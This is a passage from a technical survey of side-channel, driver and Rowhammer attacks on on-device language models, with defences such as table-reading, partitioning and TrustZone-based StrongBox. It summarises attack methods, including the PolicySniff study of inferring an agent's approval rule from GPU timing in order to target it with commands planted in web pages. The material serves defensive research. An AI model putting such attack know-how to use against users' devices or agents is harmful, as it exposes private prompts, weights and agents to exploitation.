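The simplest protection against the model-file attack is to load a private copy of the model into memory, which the llama.cpp server has options for. In tests by Gao and colleagues, llama.cpp took 17% longer to load a model without mapping the file, and running two or more copies of llama.cpp used nearly 32% more memory. Someone who runs only one copy would mainly notice the slower start. But if the operating system merges identical memory, a spy with its own copy of a public model could end up sharing memory with the user again, so the user would also have to turn that feature off.

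Restricting who can open the file would avoid the slower loading. Gao and colleagues suggest having the operating system check which programs may share the model's memory. They found no such check in current local programs. Running the model server under its own user account and making the file unreadable to everyone else might have a similar effect.

Neither measure protects the detokenizer, whose table is already private. Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks the L1 measurement but, according to Weiss and colleagues, reduces the processor's performance by 25% to 35%. A model whose layers run on the GPU would probably slow down less, but other programs would still slow down. Turning off multithreading would not stop Flush+Reload on the model file, which works from any core.

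A program could also do the embedding lookup on the GPU, as the Transformers library does. On a desktop with a separate graphics card, this prevents a spy program on the CPU from observing the lookup, but on an M1 it would expose the lookup to the attack through the cache that the CPU and GPU share.

### Reading the whole table

If a program reads every row of the table for every token and keeps only the row it needs, the cache pattern is the same whatever the token is. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per row, this means reading

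128,256 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

for each token, instead of 8 KB. That sounds prohibitive, but decoding already reads every other weight in the model once per token, according to *LLM case study*, a chapter in an online guide to Apple's neural processor. Compared with that traffic, the increase is modest for some models and large for others:

| Model (16-bit weights) | Embedding table | Normal reads per token | Increase |
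|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 131 MB | about 2.1 GB | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.05 GB | about 15 GB | 7% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 604 MB | about 2 GB | 30% |

The token lookup table makes up a large share of Gemma 3's weights because the model is small and has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Compression shrinks the table and the other weights alike, so the table's share would stay roughly the same.

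The delay can be longer than expected from these percentages on a computer with a separate graphics card, where the CPU has to read the table from slower main memory. Gao and colleagues' test machine could read at most 51.2 GB per second. The table in Phi-3.5-mini is about 197 MB, so reading it would add nearly 4 milliseconds to the 10 that each token already took. The model can't begin the next token until it has the row, so the reply would appear at just over 70 tokens per second instead of 100. The delay would matter less during prefill, because one pass through the table could serve every token in the prompt.

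Hiding detokenizer lookups this way would take much less time. The longest token in Llama 3.2's vocabulary is 128 bytes, so a table with every entry padded to that length would be 16.4 MB. The same computer could read all of it in about a third of a millisecond.

### Decoys and moving tables

Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading some random rows as decoys instead of reading the whole table. Decoys read at random moments would be easy to filter out, since real tokens arrive at a steady pace. Reading them together with the real row would work better, but a few decoys are unlikely to be enough, because in the M1 attack a language model chose the correct token from about 23 candidates most of the time.

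Weiss and colleagues consider shuffling the detokenizer's table while the program runs. They think this would mainly make the attack take more work, because an attacker can learn the new layout with another round of prompts. But that round takes about six minutes, while rearranging a table of a few megabytes should take only milliseconds. A program that shuffled the table after every reply would leave an attacker very little time to use a profile. Nobody has tested this, and the shuffling itself would have to avoid revealing where each entry went.

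Hornetz and colleagues measured a more thorough version of the idea for the tokenizer. They stored the Llama 3.2 vocabulary in a data structure designed to make lookups indistinguishable by their memory accesses. On a desktop processor, this was 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table, but each token still took only microseconds, which is negligible next to the milliseconds a model takes to generate one. The same technique might hide which embedding rows are read, with far less memory traffic than reading the whole table, but they tested it only on the much smaller entries that link pieces of text to token numbers.

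## Timing, contention and performance counters: what GPU activity reveals

Even if a program hides its table lookups and clears its memory, how much it uses the GPU still depends on what it is computing. A large layer takes longer than a small one, for example. Another process on the same GPU can detect this because its own work slows down when the two programs need the same hardware, an effect called contention.

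Many GPUs also have performance counters, which keep running totals of events such as cache misses and memory reads. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs expose these counters more openly than CPUs do. Contention and the counters show an attacker how much work the GPU did and when, but not the values a network computes.

### Counters on NVIDIA cards

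In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues used performance counters to find the size of a neural network running on a GeForce GTX 745, a desktop card. Their spy program ran small kernels alongside the network and read the counters after each one. The counters covered only the spy's own kernels, but when the network used more of the shared cache, more of the spy's reads missed it. The spy's counts therefore changed with the network's size.

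A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified the size of the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, with 88.6% precision. The victim was a small benchmark program, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

The researchers also spied on the Chrome browser by repeatedly checking how much GPU memory was free, which any program could do. They identified with about 90% accuracy which of 200 popular websites someone had opened, though precision fell to 59% with Chrome's default settings at the time. The same check revealed the timing of key presses in Facebook's password box, because the browser redrew the box immediately after each press.

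UC Riverside (2018), the researchers' university, reported that NVIDIA planned a patch that would let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. *Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) got around this restriction. According to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the attackers installed an older driver without the patch in their own virtual machine. The victim was training a network in another virtual machine on the same GPU, an arrangement found on servers. An unprivileged app on a laptop could not replace the driver.

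*Leaky DNN* used the delay that occurs when a GPU switches between programs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this delay to infer the types and order of a network's layers. After *Leaky DNN*, O'Brien Weiss (2023), in *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs*, correctly identified all of PyTorch's vision architectures using only totals for a whole run instead of measurements over time.

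### Key presses on Android phones

*Eavesdropping User Credentials via GPU Side Channels on Smartphones* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows how to work out what people type from the counters of Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs. When someone presses a key on an Android on-screen keyboard, the GPU draws an enlarged copy of the letter over the existing picture. Each letter changes the counters by a slightly different amount, and from these changes an unprivileged app could correctly infer more than 80% of the usernames and passwords typed.

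The attack did not target a neural network, but people type prompts on the same keyboard. Long prompts may be harder to recover than passwords if predictive text or swiping replaces individual key presses. Dictating a prompt would avoid this signal.

### Timing without counters

Kim and colleagues showed that a spy doesn't need performance counters. NVIDIA cards interrupt a kernel that outlasts its program's turn on the GPU. On the three desktop cards they tested (RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090), a turn lasted at most about 2.1 milliseconds.

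The spy runs a kernel that does nothing for 2.5 milliseconds. It uses up its first turn, waits while the victim has a turn, and finishes in the remaining 0.4 milliseconds. If the whole process takes 4.5 milliseconds, the victim's turn must have lasted about

4.5 − 2.5 = 2 milliseconds.

Repeating this gives a record of how long the victim used the GPU each time. Kim and colleagues used such records to identify which of 20 image-recognition models someone was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (An F1 score combines how often the spy's answers are right with how many cases it finds.) When they ran other programs on the GPU and changed the number of programs between profiling and attack, the score fell to as low as 50%. Training repeats the same work many times, so a spy would get much less data from a short question to a chat model.

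### Why these signals do not reveal the weights

A GPU generally takes as long to multiply by 0.31 as by 0.87, so the time a layer takes reveals its size but almost nothing about its weights. *DeepSteal* (2021) noted that no side channel had yet extracted detailed weights, for essentially this reason. None of the GPU activity attacks described here has recovered exact weights either.

Leaked layer sizes could reveal part of a design that a company wants to keep secret, but a competitor would still have to train the model. For a public model, the main risk is that a spy could identify it, the first step in several of the leftover-data attacks.

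The text is also fairly safe from timing attacks in an ordinary model, because every token takes about the same amount of work. A spy could probably still estimate the length of a reply from how long the GPU was busy.

### Detecting an AI agent's approval rule

In mixture-of-experts models, the GPU's work depends on the text. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *PolicySniff* (November 2026), Fu, Shao and colleagues used this dependence to detect a hidden instruction given to an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as deleting files or sending messages.

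The agent had instructions either to ask the user before any consequential action or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who plants malicious commands in web pages would rather target agents that don't ask. The researchers did not test whether such an attack is more successful when the attacker knows which instruction the agent has.

The agent used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a public model, on an NVIDIA A100, a server GPU. The spy program repeatedly timed its own tiny kernel, using Kim and colleagues' technique. It had no access to the agent's prompts, replies or performance counters. But the attacker knew the model, both possible instructions, and the exact tasks and their order, and had already measured each task under both instructions on the same GPU. No other program used the GPU during the attack.

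The agent had finished processing its instruction before the measurements began. The software stores the intermediate results to avoid repeating this work, and the activations for every later token depend on them. The router therefore chose different experts for the same task, depending on the instruction. The software ran each chosen expert separately, so the number of different experts affected the total time. In one test, requests finished 83 milliseconds sooner on average when the agent had to ask first.

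In the main test, the spy identified the instruction with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On tasks where both instructions led to the same decision, its accuracy was still 88.8%, so it learned more than the agent's decisions alone would have revealed. In a separate test, a spy on a different GPU did no better than chance.

The measurements also slowed the agent down considerably:

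| Pause between the spy's measurements | Accuracy | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|
| no spy | none | 2.5 s |
| 5 ms | 62.5% | 3.8 s |
| 1 ms | 93.8% | 7.5 s |
| no pause | 95.8% | 11.8 s |

A user would probably notice a program that made every request take three times as long, but might not suspect spying. The attack also requires that no third program use the GPU, and a laptop's GPU is often drawing the screen as well. Fu and colleagues tested only one model with two known instructions, so the spy had to recover a single bit, which is far easier than reading an unknown prompt would be.

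### Recovering text from expert choices

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) recovered much more text, but they had more access to the machine. Their GPU experiments ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a desktop workstation card. The model has 64 experts per layer, and its router chooses 6 of them for each token.

During prefill, the model gathers all the tokens assigned to each expert and processes them together. A spy can then learn only how many tokens each expert received:

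*Lᵢ* = Σₜ *Sᵢ,ₜ*

*Sᵢ,ₜ* is 1 if token *t* uses expert *i*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has four experts and uses two per token. If the three tokens of a prompt use experts 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 3, the counts for experts 1 to 4 are 3, 0, 2 and 1. Prompts about different illnesses tend to produce different counts, although another prompt could produce the same ones.

The spy obtained these counts through NVIDIA's profiling tool, which showed how many threads each expert used. A classifier then used the counts to identify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. It was 99.8% accurate on short prompts that followed a template the attacker knew, but only 56.5% accurate on short prompts in free wording, even when the researchers gave it the exact counts.

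During decoding, a spy can see which experts each token uses. There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 experts out of 64, and the model makes a new choice in each of 26 layers, so the pattern often identifies the token. To find the chosen experts, the spy used a cache in which the GPU keeps recent address translations. Access to an expert's memory is faster if the model has just used that expert. The spy identified 94.3% of the experts correctly and recovered 82.5% of the reply's tokens. (The 92.8% in the paper's abstract is for a model running on a CPU.)

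The reply attack works only if the spy can access the memory pages that hold the victim's experts. This condition is hard to meet because two separate programs on a GPU normally load their own copies of a model. The spy also has to prepare the cache before each token and check it afterwards. With three other copies of the model running, the attack identified only 68.3% of the experts.

It is also unclear whether the profiling tool requires administrator rights. Ding and colleagues say it does not, but Kim and colleagues say NVIDIA restricted its performance counters to privileged users after the 2018 attacks. The test machine may have had the restriction turned off, or the restriction may not cover thread counts.

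Models with fewer experts leaked less. With exact counts from TinyMixtral, which has four experts per layer, the researchers identified the illness in 47.3% of short template prompts and 9.5% of short, freely worded prompts.

### Reading the screen instead of the network

Even if a device protects its model well, the chat app has to show the reply to the user. The GPU usually draws that text with the rest of the screen, so an attacker who recovers the pixels from leftover registers or through a side channel can read it. The attacker can also read the prompt if it is still visible in the chat window.

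*GPU.zip*, a side channel made public in September 2023, exploits the way GPUs compress graphical data to save memory bandwidth. Plain areas compress better than detailed ones, so they produce less memory traffic. A malicious web page can embed another site, apply graphics filters that depend on the colour of one hidden pixel, and infer that colour from how long the drawing takes. In Chrome, the researchers recovered the username of a logged-in Wikipedia user. They tested integrated GPUs from AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel and Qualcomm and a separate NVIDIA GPU, and had at least preliminary evidence that all of them were affected. No GPU maker had committed to a patch by September 2023.

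Most websites that handle sensitive data block this attack by refusing to let other sites embed them. A local chat program that runs in a browser window would need to do the same.

*Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) infers pixel colours from heat and power use rather than from compression. Drawing some colours takes more power than drawing others, and a chip slows down when it reaches its power or temperature limit, so drawing speed can reveal a pixel's colour. The paper's browser attacks recovered pixels with 60% to 94% accuracy on a range of devices, but took 8 to 22 seconds per pixel, so recovering a single word would take hours.

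*Pixnapping* (Wang, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) brought the compression attack to Android apps. A malicious app that needs no permissions opens another app, places nearly transparent windows over it, and times how long the phone takes to blur selected pixels. On four Google Pixel models, from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 9, the researchers recovered complete six-digit login codes from Google Authenticator in 29% to 73% of attempts, in under 30 seconds on average.

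Reading a chat would take much longer, because the attack reads at most about two pixels per second. A line of text 600 pixels wide and 20 pixels high would take more than an hour and a half. An attacker could save time by checking only a few pixels per letter, but the text would still have to stay in the same place on the screen.

Google released a partial fix in September 2025 that limited how apps could use blurring. The researchers found a way around it, and Google announced a second patch for December 2025. Phones that stopped receiving updates before then are probably still vulnerable.

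### Restricting counters, adding noise and separating programs

Blocking access to performance counters is easy and affects few people besides developers. It would stop the 2018 counter-based attack and the one on Adreno phones, but not Kim and colleagues' spy program, which only times its own work. Less precise timing functions would make that attack harder, though Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other clocks.

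Giving programs less precise information can also hinder spying. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested this on the query for free GPU memory, using 50 websites. Limiting how often a program could make the query still left the spy with 40% precision. Rounding the result to the nearest 8 MB reduced precision to about 7%, and combining 4 MB rounding with a limit on queries reduced it to almost 4%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test them.

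Background noise offers weaker protection, because an attacker can train a classifier under the same conditions. When the number of other programs stayed constant, Kim and colleagues' spy still reached an F1 score of about 86%. A model can instead do dummy work so that its activity always looks the same. Fu and colleagues tested this by replaying a model's choices of experts on a separate programmable chip. The dummy work reduced the spy's accuracy almost to chance but more than doubled the time the chip was active. On a phone, this could noticeably shorten battery life.

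Software for mixture-of-experts models can avoid some of this overhead by combining the chosen experts into a fixed sequence of kernels. Fu and colleagues found that vLLM, a program for serving language models, launched the same 216 kernels in all 360 decoding steps they checked, but they did not test whether the kernels' running times still differed. In another test, they moved the approval rule from the agent's prompt to a separate program that enforced it, and the spy could no longer tell the two settings apart.

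The most thorough option is to keep untrusted programs off the GPU while the model is running. NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that eliminating such side channels would greatly reduce performance, and recommended separating programs with features of its recent server GPUs. One of these, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides a GPU into parts with their own compute units and memory. Fu and colleagues' timing spy detected nothing from a neighbouring part, but *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a side channel that crosses the boundary between parts and can reveal which language model is running on the other side.

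Laptop GPUs do not have MIG, so the user would have to close other programs or rely on the operating system to schedule them separately. Trail of Bits found that phones already restrict GPU work by background apps. That does not stop Pixnapping, because the malicious app is in the foreground and makes Android draw another app's screen underneath its own windows.

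## Driver and page-table flaws: reading another app's GPU memory directly

A mistake in the GPU's driver or firmware can let an attacker read a model's memory while the model is using it, rather than just infer what the model is doing from timing and contention. GPU makers fix such mistakes every year, and attackers have used several of them on real phones.

### How page tables keep apps apart

A GPU keeps programs' memory separate the way a CPU does, by giving each program its own page table, which maps the program's addresses to blocks of physical memory called pages. On recent NVIDIA cards, a page can be 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026).

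Suppose a chat model keeps some of its weights in physical page 1,200, and a photo editor keeps a picture in physical page 3,248. The editor's page table has an entry for page 3,248 but none for page 1,200, so the editor can't reach the weights through any address. If something changes that entry to point to page 1,200, the GPU will fetch the weights when the editor tries to read its picture. The GPU has no other record of which app owns the page, so it won't detect the error.

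A single wrong page-table entry exposes one page, but an app that can edit its own table can expose everything by pointing entries at any memory it chooses. With 2 MB pages, about 8,000 entries would cover a 16 GB model. Because a phone's CPU and GPU share memory, the app could also read the chat program's text, unless the chip separately limits what the GPU may access.

Apps can't normally edit these tables. Part of the driver runs inside each app without special privileges, and another part runs in the operating system's kernel and manages the tables. Apps send requests to the privileged part through driver calls. Most attacks on Android's drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU, mainly through this interface, according to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs*.

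### The Adreno flaws of 2025

Qualcomm's *June 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) lists three flaws in Adreno graphics that attackers may already have been using: CVE-2025-21479, CVE-2025-21480 and CVE-2025-27038. Qualcomm rated the first two critical. Both allowed unauthorised GPU commands to run and corrupt memory, and Qualcomm describes them identically except that CVE-2025-21480 concerns graphics on Windows.

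An Adreno GPU runs lists of commands from the driver and from apps. The security blogger xploitbengineer explains that only the driver's list may contain privileged commands, including the one that updates the page tables. CVE-2025-21479 was a flaw in this kind of authorisation. An app that controls the page tables can, in principle, read and change other apps' memory.

Qualcomm's severity score of 8.6 out of 10 is based on an attacker who has no privileges on the device but needs the user to do something, such as open an app. The affected chips range from the cheap Snapdragon 4 Gen 1 to the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 used in expensive phones. The Windows flaw also affects the SC8380XP, a laptop chip sold as the Snapdragon X Elite.

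Neither Qualcomm nor Google gave details of the attacks when Qualcomm announced the flaws. SecurityWeek thought the phrase "limited, targeted exploitation" might point to commercial spyware.

The fixes took months to reach users. Qualcomm received the reports of the two critical flaws on 24 January 2025, told its customers on 3 February and had patches ready for phone makers in May. SecurityWeek reported that Google's Android update with the 5 August patch level fixed two Qualcomm issues, including one that attackers had exploited. US federal agencies had to install fixes for all three flaws by 24 June, according to The Hacker News (2025). That was six weeks before the August patch level, though some phone makers may have released Qualcomm's patches earlier.

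Another exploited Qualcomm graphics flaw, CVE-2026-21385, followed within a year. The software added user-supplied data without checking how much space it had. Qualcomm received a report of the flaw on 18 December 2025, and Google patched it in March 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw affected well over 200 chipsets, according to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*.

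Some attacks don't require the victim to install a malicious app. Sharma (2026), in *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones*, describes a campaign that combined a Chrome bug with a flaw in the Adreno driver. Victims only had to open an infected web page in an outdated version of Chrome. The attackers took cookies, saved logins, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords. Both flaws already had patches, so phones with current updates were safe from this attack.

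### A Mali driver that freed memory too early

Google estimates that about 45% of Android devices use the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes how that driver could mark memory as free while an app could still write to it. If the driver then used the same memory for a GPU page table, the app could rewrite the table.

On a Pixel 8, this gave an ordinary app access to all of the operating system kernel's memory, and so full control of the phone. The researcher expected the attack to work on the Pixel 7 and 9 too, with small changes.

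The test phone had memory tagging turned on. This hardware check is designed to catch this kind of error by labeling each block of memory and each pointer to it, then blocking an access if the labels don't match. It didn't stop this attack, probably because the app reached the freed memory through its own addresses and the check covered only accesses by the operating system's core.

Arm received the report on 12 December 2024 and released a fixed driver on 2 May 2025. Google included the fix in that month's Android update, so Pixel owners got it quickly. Google had been slower before. In January 2023, the blogger kyeojy found that the Pixel 7 still had a vulnerable Mali driver although Arm had already released a fix.

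A fix can also go unnoticed if it isn't labelled as a security fix. Arm fixed another Mali flaw, CVE-2024-4610, in November 2022, but didn't warn until June 2024 that attackers were using it. Arm told The Hacker News (2024) that it had reclassified the problem because of new information. A phone maker that took only labelled security fixes could have left its customers exposed for a year and a half.

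### Copying a model from a workstation card

The public accounts of these phone flaws do not mention anyone stealing data from a neural network. Lin and colleagues did copy a model's weights, but on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card for desktop workstations and servers. Their program, which had no special privileges, exploited a weakness in the memory chips to attack the GPU's page tables.

These chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Accessing the same rows of a chip very rapidly can drain charge from a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, an effect called Rowhammer. If the bit belongs to a page-table entry, the entry can then point to another page. In the earlier example, flipping the bit worth 2,048 turns 3,248 into 1,200, which would redirect the photo editor to the model's weights. Lin and colleagues instead redirected an entry to a page table, which let them edit that table and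 read all of the card's memory.

The attack was tested on four families of public language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Copying a running model's roughly 16 GB of weights took about a minute and a half. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, were then compared with those of known models. Fine-tuned versions had a similarity of at least 0.97 to their own family's base model, but the margin over other families was sometimes narrow. Mistral models, for example, scored 0.94 against Llama 2.

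The researchers used the copies only to identify the models and did not rebuild a working model. An attacker who had all the weights and knew the model's design could presumably do so. LeftoverLocals, by comparison, exposed at most about 2% of a model's weights in one pass.

The researchers did not try to capture activations or text. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded, but most activations disappear almost immediately. In another test, the researchers tried to steal cryptographic keys that were each in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and they recovered the whole key in only 44 of 1,000 attempts.

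Some activations last much longer, however. To avoid repeating work, a language model keeps two lists of numbers per layer for every token in the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 16-bit numbers, this comes to

2 × 32 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token,

or about 131 MB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. At the speed of the weight-copying test, around 180 MB per second, an attacker could copy all of it in under a second. In the first layer, these numbers depend only on the token and its position. An attacker with the weights could therefore compare them with a precomputed table, much as in the GPT-2 attack on leftover registers, and should be able to recover both the prompt and the reply in order. No one seems to have tried this through a page-table flaw.

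It is unclear whether Rowhammer threatens laptops. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080, so they simulated flips to test a later stage of the attack, in which the attacker uses the GPU to take control of the whole computer. The A6000 attack required error-correcting memory to be off. Turning it on slows the card by up to 10%. By late 2026, a newer attack called GPUThor could flip bits even on GPUs with error correction.

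### PAGE404 and moving memory between processors

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a more recent attack, a side channel that also gets around GPU isolation but does not read another program's memory. The researchers tested it only on NVIDIA's GH200, a server module whose CPU and GPU have separate memories.

Hardware counters on this GPU track how often a program reads data from the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves a 64 KB page of that data into the GPU's own memory, where later reads are faster. Programs share the counters and the driver even when MIG, NVIDIA's partitioning feature, has divided the GPU between them. The spy repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and measures how long they take. The moves take longer when another program is keeping the driver busy.

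The spy used these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained the classifier on one cloud provider's machines and tested it on another's. They could also estimate the combined length of a prompt and its reply to within 4.6 tokens on average, though they tested this on only 20 prompts and one model. NVIDIA told the researchers it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was too coarse.

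Phones and MacBooks with Apple chips have unified memory, so they don't need to move data in this way. A laptop with a separate NVIDIA card has two memories, and its driver can move pages between them. On ordinary cards, the driver typically moves a page after the GPU tries to use it and finds it missing, rather than by counting reads. Other programs might delay those moves too, but the GH200 results don't show whether a spy could learn anything useful from the delays.

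### How driver flaws compare with side channels

A phone owner is more likely to be attacked through a GPU driver flaw than through a side-channel attack on a local model. Attackers have repeatedly used driver flaws against real people, while the side-channel attacks on neural networks come from research laboratories. New driver flaws also appear often. The March 2026 Android update alone fixed seven issues in Imagination's PowerVR GPUs and one in Mali, according to Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026).

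A driver flaw also gives the attacker much more than SLAC did. SLAC recovered most of a reply, but with some wrong words and only under favourable conditions. An app that uses a driver flaw to take over the operating system can read the exact prompt and reply from the chat program's memory, without knowing anything about the model. Attackers who want the conversation therefore have easier ways to get it than stealing activations, which may be why there are no reports of anyone using these flaws to do that.

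Unpublished weights are a more plausible target. A phone's owner usually can't read another app's private memory, but could use a driver flaw to take control of the phone and copy the weights. Only something like a trusted execution environment could then keep them secret.

Side channels tend to last longer than driver flaws, though, because an update can fix a driver but can't remove the M1's shared cache, which is part of the chip. Attackers also have reason to save unpublished driver flaws for a few valuable targets, because wide use makes discovery more likely. A published flaw can still work against anyone with an outdated phone, as in the Chrome campaign.

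### Making the driver harder to attack

Google and Arm have reduced the number of driver calls that ordinary apps can make. They separated the Mali driver calls that apps need for normal work from those that measure performance and those that are obsolete or only for driver development. Google's *GPU syscall filtering* describes how phone makers can enforce these categories, starting with the Android 16 QPR2 update. The filter blocks obsolete and development calls and limits performance calls to debugging tools and apps in debugging mode. Before blocking any calls, Google logged which ones would fail so that it could find apps that depended on them.

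Filtering driver calls can block attacks on undiscovered flaws, and restricting the performance calls may also make it harder to spy through performance counters. But a filter can't block calls that every app needs. CVE-2025-0072 involved the queues through which apps normally send work to Mali GPUs, so a filter would have had to allow them. CVE-2025-21479 concerned commands that the GPU itself carries out, which a filter on driver calls does not inspect.

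Writing drivers in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent many other errors, because these languages check that a program stays within the memory it has reserved and stops using it once it is freed. These checks would probably have prevented CVE-2026-21385, which came from a missing space check. They might not have prevented the Mali flaw, because the driver manages physical pages itself, and the compiler can check those pages only if the programmers build the rules for using them into the code. A memory-safe language also would not stop a GPU from accepting a command it should have refused.

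Lin and colleagues suggest keeping page tables apart from apps' data in GPU memory, which would make it much harder to flip bits in them. They also found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from the GPU without checking them. Checking those values would stop an attacker who controls the GPU from taking over the rest of the computer, but not from reading GPU memory.

Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, protection depends mostly on how quickly phones receive the fix. Google can update some parts of Android through its Play store, but GPU driver fixes generally have to come from the phone maker. Adam Boynton of the security firm Jamf told Computer Weekly that this can take from days to months on company phones. During that time, attackers can study the publicly known flaw while the phones remain exposed.

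## Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment

Patching a GPU driver protects a model from other apps, but not from a phone's owner who has taken control of the operating system. Many apps do little to stop such an owner. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, examined 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did nothing to protect their models, so anyone who unpacked the app could read the weights.

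Encrypting the model file helps only until the app runs. The app has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory. Sun and colleagues extracted models from 66% of the apps that used some protection. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) still described a significant portion of on-device models as completely unprotected, and many of the others as easy to copy while in use.

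A trusted execution environment keeps the decrypted weights in memory that the operating system can't read. In principle, a program could instead compute directly on encrypted data, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the slowdown at two to four orders of magnitude. A reply that normally takes ten seconds would take about 17 minutes to 28 hours.

### TrustZone's two worlds

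Most phones have a trusted execution environment called TrustZone, which Arm has built into its main processor designs since 2004. TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted apps for tasks such as generating keys. A CPU core switches between the worlds through the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip. A memory controller blocks the normal world from reading secure memory.

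TrustZone suits small tasks. Its secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory, according to Moon and colleagues, while the weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 8 GB at 8 bits each. The memory controller can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken block of physical memory. Large unbroken blocks are hard to find on a running phone, so manufacturers usually set secure memory aside when the phone starts. Permanently reserving 8 GB would leave a 12 GB phone with only 4 GB for everything else.

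The accelerator is the other difficulty. Ordinary apps need the GPU and the NPU, so manufacturers normally assign both to the normal world. Moving one into the secure world would also require moving its driver. Arm's driver for an older family of Mali GPUs has about 30,000 lines of code, and the driver for the NPU in Rockchip's RK3588 chip has over 60,000, counting the parts of Linux it depends on.

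More code in the secure world is also a risk for the phone's user, because the secure world can read all of the normal world's memory. *ASTER* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which an ordinary Android app exploits a bug in a trusted app, then uses the trusted app's privileges to read or change Android's own memory. Running a chat model in the secure world would therefore protect the company's weights but put the user's data at greater risk, because a bug in the model could expose everything else on the phone.

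A model could run entirely on the CPU in the secure world, but this is extremely slow. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured 164 seconds for Llama 3 8B to read a 512-token prompt this way on a board with an RK3588 chip.

### StrongBox: checking an untrusted GPU driver

*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) left the GPU driver in the normal world and added a small program to the secure monitor to check the driver's work. The trusted code came to 1,366 lines. Deng, Wang and colleagues ran it on an Arm Juno R2 development board with a Mali-T624 GPU and unified memory.

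The driver still places each of the network's buffers within a reserved 256 MB of memory, but the sensitive data in them is encrypted and the driver doesn't have the key. Before a protected GPU kernel runs, StrongBox uses a second layer of page tables to block the operating system's access to the pages that hold the kernel's code and data. The operating system's own tables translate a program's addresses into addresses that the operating system treats as physical, and the second layer translates those into the real physical addresses. Only StrongBox controls the second layer, so once it removes a page from that layer, the operating system has no address that leads to the page.

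Other hardware, such as a storage controller, can read memory without going through the CPU's page tables. StrongBox uses TrustZone's memory controller to block those reads. It also inspects the GPU's page table, since a hostile driver could have directed the network's output to a page that a photo editor can read. If the page table passes inspection, StrongBox decrypts the data in place.

The GPU itself could also leak the data if another program's kernel ran at the same time. The driver therefore holds back all other GPU work and waits until the GPU is idle. StrongBox cuts off the operating system's access to the GPU's control registers, checks for hidden jobs in case the driver left any running, and starts the protected kernel itself. When the kernel finishes, the GPU notifies StrongBox before Android can use the GPU again.

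StrongBox then encrypts the results, erases the inputs and temporary values, and unlocks the memory. If an attacker stops the app before it finishes, the decrypted data stays locked, and StrongBox erases it before the next protected app can start.

Repeating all this for every kernel would make a neural network very slow. Developers can instead tell StrongBox which buffers the next kernel will need. StrongBox keeps those buffers decrypted between kernels but blocks the operating system and the GPU from reading them. In a benchmark with 4,094 kernels, this shortened the run from 37 minutes to 52 seconds, compared with 49 seconds without any protection.

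Across six general benchmarks, StrongBox added 4.70% to 15.26% to the running time. Deng and colleagues also tested three image-recognition networks:

| Network | Weights | Unprotected | With StrongBox | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.2 MB | 333 ms | 342 ms | 2.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 4.6 MB | 784 ms | 851 ms | 8.5% |
| MobileNet-v1 | 16.2 MB | 889 ms | 1,064 ms | 19.7% |

In these three tests, StrongBox encrypted the networks' inputs and outputs but only checked the weights for tampering. The figures therefore measure the overhead of protecting a user's image. To keep a company's weights secret too, StrongBox would have to decrypt them before use, which would change the overhead.

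The approach would also be hard to extend to a language model. StrongBox took about 101 milliseconds to lock and check MobileNet's 16.2 MB of weights, a rate of roughly 160 MB per second. At that rate, 8 GB of weights would take around 50 seconds, and they would not fit into the 256 MB area. A newer chip would be faster, but a phone maker would still have to change its secure monitor. Moon and colleagues see this as an obstacle because that software is usually proprietary.

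### TZ-LLM: protected memory that grows on demand

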